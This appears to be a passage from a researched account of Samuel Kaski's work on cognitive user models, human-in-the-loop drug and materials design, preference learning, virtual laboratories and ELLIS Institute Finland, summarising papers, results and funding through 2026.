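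Hämäläinen, Çelikok and Kaski (2022) did test a wrong model in *Differentiable User Models*, a paper mainly about speed. The more realistic user models from cognitive science are simulators. They can generate the behaviour of a given kind of person, but there is no formula for inferring the kind of person from the behaviour, so a program has to run them many times. Earlier researchers had used 700 hours of processor time for a single inference with a model of how people's eyes search a drop-down menu.

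Hämäläinen and colleagues did most of this computing in advance by training a neural network on about 1,000 simulated users to predict each user's next action from a few earlier actions. The network is differentiable, which means that standard training methods, which adjust a network in many small steps, can work with it. It needed no further training for a new user, and a prediction took about 8 milliseconds. They then built an assistant that watched a simulated user search one submenu and suggested where to look next. It cut the average search time from 4.77 to 2.59 seconds, nearly matching the 2.58 seconds achieved with an assistant that had been told the target.

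To create the wrong model, Hämäläinen and colleagues made about 35 per cent of the simulated eye movements random. A network trained only on this model still predicted 86.5 per cent of the actions of correctly simulated users, compared with 95.5 per cent for one trained on the right model. Adding some data from the correct population narrowed the gap. Random errors are easier to handle than systematic ones because they tend to average out, whereas systematic errors about people would mislead the assistant in the same direction every time. The researchers left systematic errors to future studies.

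### Correcting a goal with a chemist's help

Iiris Sundin, who had led the study with myeloma specialists, turned next to the drug design problem that Kaski had used as his example. *Human-in-the-loop assisted de novo molecular design* (Sundin, Voronov and colleagues, 2022) worked with REINVENT, an open-source program that generates molecules and learns to produce ones that score highly. Chemists have to write the scoring function themselves. They usually run the program, look through the results and adjust the function by hand until the molecules improve.

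A typical scoring function multiplies several terms, one for each property such as weight or solubility:

$$S(x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \phi_k\left(c_k(x)\right)^{w_k}$$

Here $c_k(x)$ is the value of property $k$ for molecule $x$, and $w_k$ is the weight of that property. The function $\phi_k$ is close to 1 if the value lies in a desired range and close to 0 otherwise. Chemists know which properties matter but are often unsure of the ranges. In the first of two methods, the chemist guesses the ranges and then judges molecules one by one as good or not. The program treats $S(x)$ as the probability that she calls a molecule good and uses Bayes' rule to correct the ranges. With a simulated chemist, the molecules improved after about 100 judgments.

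The second method handles properties that have no ready-made formula by learning a score from the chemist's ratings. Sundin and colleagues tried it with one real medicinal chemist, a co-author of the paper. In each of three sessions, the chemist rated 100 molecules for how likely they were to act on the dopamine receptor DRD2. REINVENT then produced molecules using the learned score, and a separate prediction model, trained on a large public data set, graded them. The average grade rose from 0.18 to 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the best session it rose from 0.33 to 0.85, and in another it did not improve because the ten starting molecules were a poor sample.

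This is very little human evidence, and no laboratory tested the molecules. The task also had a correct answer, so the sessions showed that the program could learn some of what the chemist knew, but not that it could work out an unstated goal, which is the aim of the first method and the subject of the fellowship. *Metis* (2024) later described an interface that would make larger trials easier. Chemists mark molecules they like or dislike and flag the parts responsible, and the generator uses this feedback in its next round.

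Sundin and colleagues assumed that the chemist's answers were noisy but right on average. They acknowledged that real answers are likely to be biased, and suggested using cognitive models to estimate the biases.

### Learning from real choices

In *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities*, presented at NeurIPS in 2024, De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues tested a cognitive model of this kind on choices made by real people. Programs that learn what people want from their choices usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, in which a person picks option $i$ with a probability proportional to $\exp(\beta f(x_i))$, where $f(x_i)$ is how much the option is worth to them. Developers use a closely related formula when they train language models on people's comparisons of answers.

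Under this formula, a new option cannot change the ratio between the probabilities of two old ones, but real choices break this rule. In the paper's example, 70 per cent of people prefer a trip to Paris and 30 per cent a trip to London, both with free coffee. Under the formula, adding a London trip without coffee cannot raise the share for London with coffee above 30 per cent. But psychologists have found that a clearly worse copy can make the original more popular, so the share might rise to 40 per cent. A program using the standard formula would then wrongly infer that people had come to value London more.

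The replacement assumes that people are unsure what each option is worth to them. They combine a rough estimate of each option's value with rough comparisons of the options' features, and choose whichever looks best. London with coffee is clearly better than at least one alternative, which is slight evidence in its favour. A person can therefore have stable preferences and still be swayed by the worse copy. The exact calculation is too slow to use, so De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues trained neural networks to approximate it, much as Hämäläinen and colleagues had done.

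They used four existing datasets of human choices, about hotels, rental properties, alternative-fuel cars and the compactness of voting districts. An extended version of their model predicted unseen choices better than the three rival models on every dataset except the one about cars, where one rival did best. They thought the car dataset had too few examples to train the network well.

Other participants had ranked some of the voting districts from most to least compact, which allowed a more direct check on whether the model had found what people valued. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the basic version of the new model scored 0.62 for agreement with these rankings, compared with 0.29 for the best rival and 0.16 for the standard Bradley-Terry model. For the rental properties, the researchers replayed the recorded answers of 75 people and let each model choose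 25 questions per person. The new models predicted the remaining answers better from the first question on.

Real people supplied the choices, but none of them worked with an assistant. To test that, De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues again used simulated people, who designed car crash structures or drainage networks, or planned how to make a molecule. About ten questions were enough to give the designers good recommendations. But the simulated designers made their choices according to the same model that the program used to interpret those choices.

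## Human-AI research teams and the change of institutions, 2025 and 2026

Kaski has directed ELLIS Institute Finland since its founding in 2025. The institute belongs to the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems (ELLIS), whose first institute opened in Tübingen, Germany, in 2023. Aalto University coordinates the Finnish institute, all 13 Finnish universities are partners, and VTT has also joined. The institute officially opened on 17 November 2025 at the AI Summit in Turku. According to ELLIS (2025), it receives annual support from Finland's Ministry of Education and Culture as well as private money. One private funder, Foundation PS, was set up by the AI entrepreneur Peter Sarlin and contributes to professorships.

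FCAI (2025) reported that the institute recruited ten principal investigators, researchers who lead their own groups, in its first year. They also became professors at six Finnish universities. In an April 2026 interview, HIIT's *ELLIS Institute Finland is launching machine learning fundamentals out of the lab*, Kaski said the institute had assembled 45 research groups and wanted about 200 new people within a few years. Most of those groups must have existed already, since the institute had made only ten new hires by then.

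Many of them presumably came through FCAI, whose eight-year Flagship programme ends in December 2026. For its second term, FCAI had expected a little over €11 million from the Academy of Finland, a small part of its total budget. The Research Council chose six new Flagships from 36 applications in the next round (*Suomen Akatemia valitsi kuusi uutta lippulaivaa*, 2026). One of them, FCAI-X, will develop new AI methods. Aalto University coordinates it (*Aalto koordinoi tekoälyn tutkimuksen lippulaivaa ja on mukana neljässä muussa hankkeessa*, 2026). The council had set aside €60 million for the new Flagships' first four years (*36 applications submitted to fifth Finnish Flagship call*, 2026). That averages €10 million each, close to what FCAI expected for its second term.

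### The European grant

Kaski also won a €2.5 million Advanced Grant from the European Research Council in 2025. It was the only such grant to Finland in that round, according to Tech.eu's *Finland’s new AI powerhouse* (2025). The five-year project is about models that fail "out of distribution", meaning in situations unlike the data they learned from.

Suppose a model learns from a laboratory's records that a reaction yields more at higher temperatures. The chemists there used fresh catalyst whenever they ran the reaction hot, but nobody wrote this down. The model predicts well as long as they keep this habit. When another laboratory runs the reaction hot with old catalyst, the prediction fails, and more records from the first laboratory would not show why. Statisticians call a hidden influence like the catalyst a confounder.

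In FCAI's *A revolution for R&D with the missing link of machine learning*, Kaski argued that training data seldom represent the situations in which people use a model. Research is an extreme case, because making something new means going beyond the existing data. Collecting more data may be expensive or impossible. He thinks asking an expert may solve this problem, provided the system keeps the expert's workload small. For example, the system could learn of a catalyst by asking a chemist one question.

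The expert would take part in a design-build-test-learn loop, in which a team designs a candidate, builds it, tests it and uses the result to design the next one. Kaski wants the system to question the expert and run simulations during this loop. He also hopes to build agents that can reason about several experts at once.

The plan assumes that experts extrapolate better than models do. Like a model, a chemist has seen only existing molecules, but she may know why they behave as they do, and that knowledge can carry over to new ones. Where she relies on habit, she could be wrong about the same molecules as the model.

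### Virtual laboratories

Kaski's group has been working on a setting for such teams since before the grant. *Virtual laboratories* (Klami, Damoulas and colleagues, 2024), a position paper that Kaski co-authored, proposes a digital environment in which scientists experiment on "digital twins", computer models of real things. Some twins represent instruments, and others represent physical or chemical processes. A third kind represents the scientist, and is a user model like those Kaski had been building since the search engine. An AI assistant uses this model to infer the scientist's goal and recommend the next step, but the scientist stays in charge. When the simulations are not enough, the laboratory calls for a physical experiment.

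Klami and colleagues expect user models to transfer between fields more easily than the other twins. A model of a chemical reaction doesn't help a construction engineer, but chemists and engineers make decisions in similar ways and share many biases. The assistant could learn from a scientist who departs from its recommendations, since she may have a harmful bias or have knowledge the algorithm lacks. Telling these two cases apart is the same problem as working out why a tourist refuses to visit a distant museum.

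No fully operational virtual laboratory existed when the paper came out. Sevilla-Salcedo, Tiihonen and colleagues (2025) then presented a prototype, VAILabs, in *Virtual Laboratories*. VAILabs is open-source software for describing and running research workflows, and they tested it by rebuilding three published studies.

One of these was a search for solar cell materials that can withstand extreme weather. The candidates were perovskites, a family of crystalline materials, with different proportions of caesium and two organic ingredients. In the original study, a program recommended a batch of compositions and researchers made them. A test chamber exposed the samples to heat, humidity and light for 100 hours and photographed them every five minutes. Another program calculated how unstable each sample was from its changes in colour.

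The recommending program used Bayesian optimisation. It fitted a model to the results so far and predicted the instability of every untested composition, along with the uncertainty of each prediction. It then recommended compositions with low predicted instability or high uncertainty, much as the search engine chose its keywords. The researchers decided when to stop. After four tests with 112 samples in total, they had found the stable region by trying only 1.8 per cent of the possible compositions on their grid.

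In VAILabs, each of these steps is a separate module, and a file describes how the modules connect. A researcher can swap one optimisation method for another without rebuilding the rest, or pause the run to inspect the results and change the settings. A chemist who knew that a recommended composition was hopeless could remove it before it spent four days in the test chamber.

The original team had worked without VAILabs, though, and the researchers' main decision in the loop was when to end it. The example therefore shows that the software can represent such a loop, but it does not measure what an expert's knowledge adds. The other two examples have the same limit. One optimised the bodies and movements of simulated robots, and the other repeated Sundin's work on molecule design with a simulated chemist. Sevilla-Salcedo and colleagues called the software a proof of concept and wrote that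 many of its benefits would appear only once scientists used it widely.

From 2023 to 2025, the universities of Helsinki and Aalto ran a project with the Finnish drug company Orion that brought the idea closer to practical use. The public funding agency Business Finland provided about €500,000. FCAI's *AI researchers and Orion boost drug development with a new virtual laboratory* describes an AI system that would advise chemists on whether to run a laboratory test or more simulations, but leave the decision to them. The researchers developed an algorithm for finding good reaction conditions and planned to test their methods with Orion.

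### One network that measures and infers

A system that works alongside a scientist has to be quick. After every measurement, it must update its posterior and then work out which of many possible measurements would be most informative, and both calculations can be slow. In *Meet the Board* (2025), ELLIS asked Kaski for a recent paper that reflected his vision of the field, and he chose one he had co-written on this problem.

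Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *ALINE*, trained a single neural network to do both jobs. It learns from simulated problems in which the program knows the true answer $\theta$. One part of the network chooses a measurement, the simulation returns a result, and the other part gives its new posterior $q$. For a single unknown, the reward for the choice is

$$R_t = \log q(\theta \mid D_t) - \log q(\theta \mid D_{t-1})$$

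where $D_t$ is all the data after measurement $t$. If a measurement raises the probability of the true answer from 0.2 to 0.5, the reward is 0.92. If the probability falls to 0.1, the reward is −0.69. The inference part meanwhile learns to give the true answer as high a probability as the data justify. It trains first on randomly chosen measurements, because until its posteriors are reasonable the rewards mean little.

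The network thus scores the measurements it chooses, but Huang and colleagues proved that the objective it maximises cannot overstate the information those measurements are expected to provide. The objective falls short of that information by the average error of the network's posterior, so better inference also gives a better signal to the part of the network that chooses measurements.

They compared ALINE with other methods on two standard problems. In the first, a program locates hidden signal sources by taking readings at chosen points. The second uses an economic model of how people value baskets of goods. The table gives a lower bound on the information gained, and the running time after any training.

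| Method | Sources: information | Sources: seconds | Baskets: information | Baskets: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random measurements | 5.17 | – | 9.05 | – |
| VPCE (no advance training) | 5.25 | 147 | 9.40 | 789 |
| DAD (trained in advance) | 7.33 | 0.0001 | 10.77 | 0.0001 |
| RL-BOED (trained in advance) | 7.70 | 0.0003 | 14.60 | 0.0004 |
| ALINE | 8.91 | 0.03 | 14.37 | 0.04 |

ALINE was best on the first problem and close to the best on the second. DAD and RL-BOED are faster, but they only choose measurements, so a separate calculation has to produce the posterior.

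A user can also specify which unknowns ALINE should focus on. In perception experiments, for example, researchers estimate how strong a signal must be before someone notices it and how often that person slips up through inattention. When set to estimate the rate of slips, ALINE chose signals that were very easy to notice, because a mistake on those is probably a slip. It was about as accurate as an established method designed for such targeted questions, and about ten times faster.

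ALINE predicted better than its rivals on three of four test functions unlike its training examples, so it can handle some unfamiliar problems. But Huang and colleagues warned that its performance can degrade when observations differ substantially from the training data, the problem the European grant is meant to solve. It also has no model of a person who steers or misunderstands, and changing its prior assumptions requires retraining.

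### Proposals that a person can evaluate

The assistants of 2022 gave advice that users could reject. In *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (September 2026), Zhu, Katt and Kaski studied what happens when the user cannot easily tell whether the advice is good. For example, a programmer might accept a small fix to her code but reject a better, sweeping rewrite because checking it would take all day.

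In their model, the user accepts a proposal with probability

$$p = \sigma\left(\kappa\left[\Delta V - \rho\, g(d)\right]\right)$$

where $\sigma$ again turns any number into a probability. $\Delta V$ is how much better the proposal is for her than what she has now, $d$ is how far it departs from that, and $g$ makes large departures disproportionately hard to evaluate. The number $\rho$ sets how much this difficulty puts her off, and $\kappa$ how decisively she responds. Take $\kappa = 1$, $\rho = 0.3$ and $g(d) = d^2$. She accepts a small fix with a gain of 2 at distance 1 about 85 per cent of the time, but a rewrite with a gain of 4 at distance 4 only 31 per cent of the time.

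The assistant does not know $\rho$ and has to learn it from her answers. A tiny change reveals almost nothing, because anyone can evaluate it. An enormous change also reveals little, because nearly everyone rejects it. Zhu and colleagues measured how informative an answer is with a standard quantity called Fisher information, which here equals $\kappa^2 g(d)^2 p(1-p)$. For the values in their illustration ($\kappa = 1$, $\rho = 0.5$, $g(d) = d^2$ and a gain equal to the distance), the formula gives:

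| Distance of the proposal | Chance that she accepts | Information about $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 12.1 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 4.5 |

The most informative proposal is one she will probably reject. Zhu and colleagues proved that, under mild technical conditions, this holds whenever the difficulty of evaluation eventually outgrows the gain. An assistant that only tries to get its proposals accepted therefore misses useful chances to learn about her.

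Their own assistant looks two proposals ahead. For each first proposal, it works out how a "yes" or a "no" would change its beliefs and what it would propose next. In the main simulation, the user moves along a short corridor that splits into four branches and wants to reach the end of one of them. The assistant has five proposals to get her there. When evaluation was difficult, it succeeded in 51.5 per cent of 200 runs, compared with 21.5 per cent for the best rival that looked only one proposal ahead. An assistant given full information about the user from the start reached 99 per cent. When evaluation was easier, looking two proposals ahead instead of one did not improve the results.

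A second simulation tested where the benefit came from. An assistant that looked two steps ahead but ignored what it would learn from the user's first answer succeeded in 55.5 per cent of runs. The full version, which took that learning into account, succeeded in 81.5 per cent. It always began with a proposal that served mainly to find out what the user wanted.

All the users were simulated using the same formula that the assistant used to interpret them. Real users may find a proposal hard to evaluate for reasons that a single distance does not capture. In code, for instance, a one-line change can affect a hundred other files. Zhu and colleagues expect the right measure to differ from task to task.

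### Kaski's public views and the health model

In 2025, Kaski told FCAI that he was working towards a future in which humans take part "one way or the other", and that the scientifically interesting challenge was how to automate with them in the loop. Automation in his virtual laboratories is not meant to remove scientists. He also returned to theory of mind, which in research would mean that an AI system understands objectives that scientists have not stated.

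In Aalto University's *Keys to growth*, also from 2025, he compared basic research to long-term, diversified investing, which brings good results over time if one does enough of it. He cautioned against seeing AI development as a competition between nations, saying that he gets the best results by choosing partners from anywhere. In 2019 he had warned that Europe could lose its researchers to China and the United States. He still held some of that concern in April 2026, when he told HIIT that the institute could contribute to Europe's "technological sovereignty". In the same interview he said he expected the biggest results to come from some graduate student who is "deeply suspicious of everything I have said".

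The institute's first large joint project is a foundation model for health care, a model that is trained on large amounts of data and can serve many purposes. Kaski said it would be the first in the world to cover a whole country. It would draw on Finland's health registers to predict when diseases start and how they progress, the use of medicines, and the results of laboratory tests. Doctors could consult it when making decisions, and officials could use it to explore what would happen if a policy changed. Researchers would work with it in secure virtual laboratories.

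The "what-if" questions are harder than the predictions because doctors tend to give stronger treatment to sicker patients. A model that simply learns from the records may therefore predict that strong treatment makes people worse. Registers may not include everything that influenced the doctor's choice. This is the same as the catalyst problem, and a larger data set does not solve it.

### Can AI do research beyond its training data?

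When Aalto University presented Kaski's project in 2025, it wrote that many popular AI tools work well only in conditions similar to their training data, and that current tools were therefore not good enough for research and development. This is too strong as a general statement.

The paper on VAILabs itself mentions counterexamples. In one project, a language model directed a team of specialist AI agents, including a chemist, a structural biologist and a critic. The team designed nanobodies, small antibody fragments, against the virus that causes COVID-19, and laboratory experiments validated the work. "Robot scientists", automated systems that form and test hypotheses, have contributed to scientific knowledge since the early 2000s. But according to Sevilla-Salcedo and colleagues, even the best still handled only narrowly defined tasks in 2025.

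A system that can run experiments can learn from their results as well as from its training data. Each round of tests corrected the solar cell program's model, so the program did not need to predict every composition correctly at the start.

Kaski's argument is stronger where new data are hard to get. Tests may take days, and in fields such as the social sciences, experiments are difficult to automate. In these cases, asking an expert a few questions may take much less time and effort than running another round of experiments.

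A system can produce new results without understanding what a scientist wants. In the solar cell search, the researchers gave the program a measure of instability to minimise. A medicinal chemist may have no such measure, and if her scoring function is wrong, a more capable system will find the wrong molecules faster. The web-searching agents that Wen and colleagues studied usually failed to notice such gaps in a researcher's question.

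Scientists must also be able to judge what a system produces. Zhu and colleagues cite research on AI-assisted programming in which users struggled with overly complex proposals and too much information from AI could make decisions worse. In materials science, results from automated discovery have already started a debate about how to ensure they are reliable.
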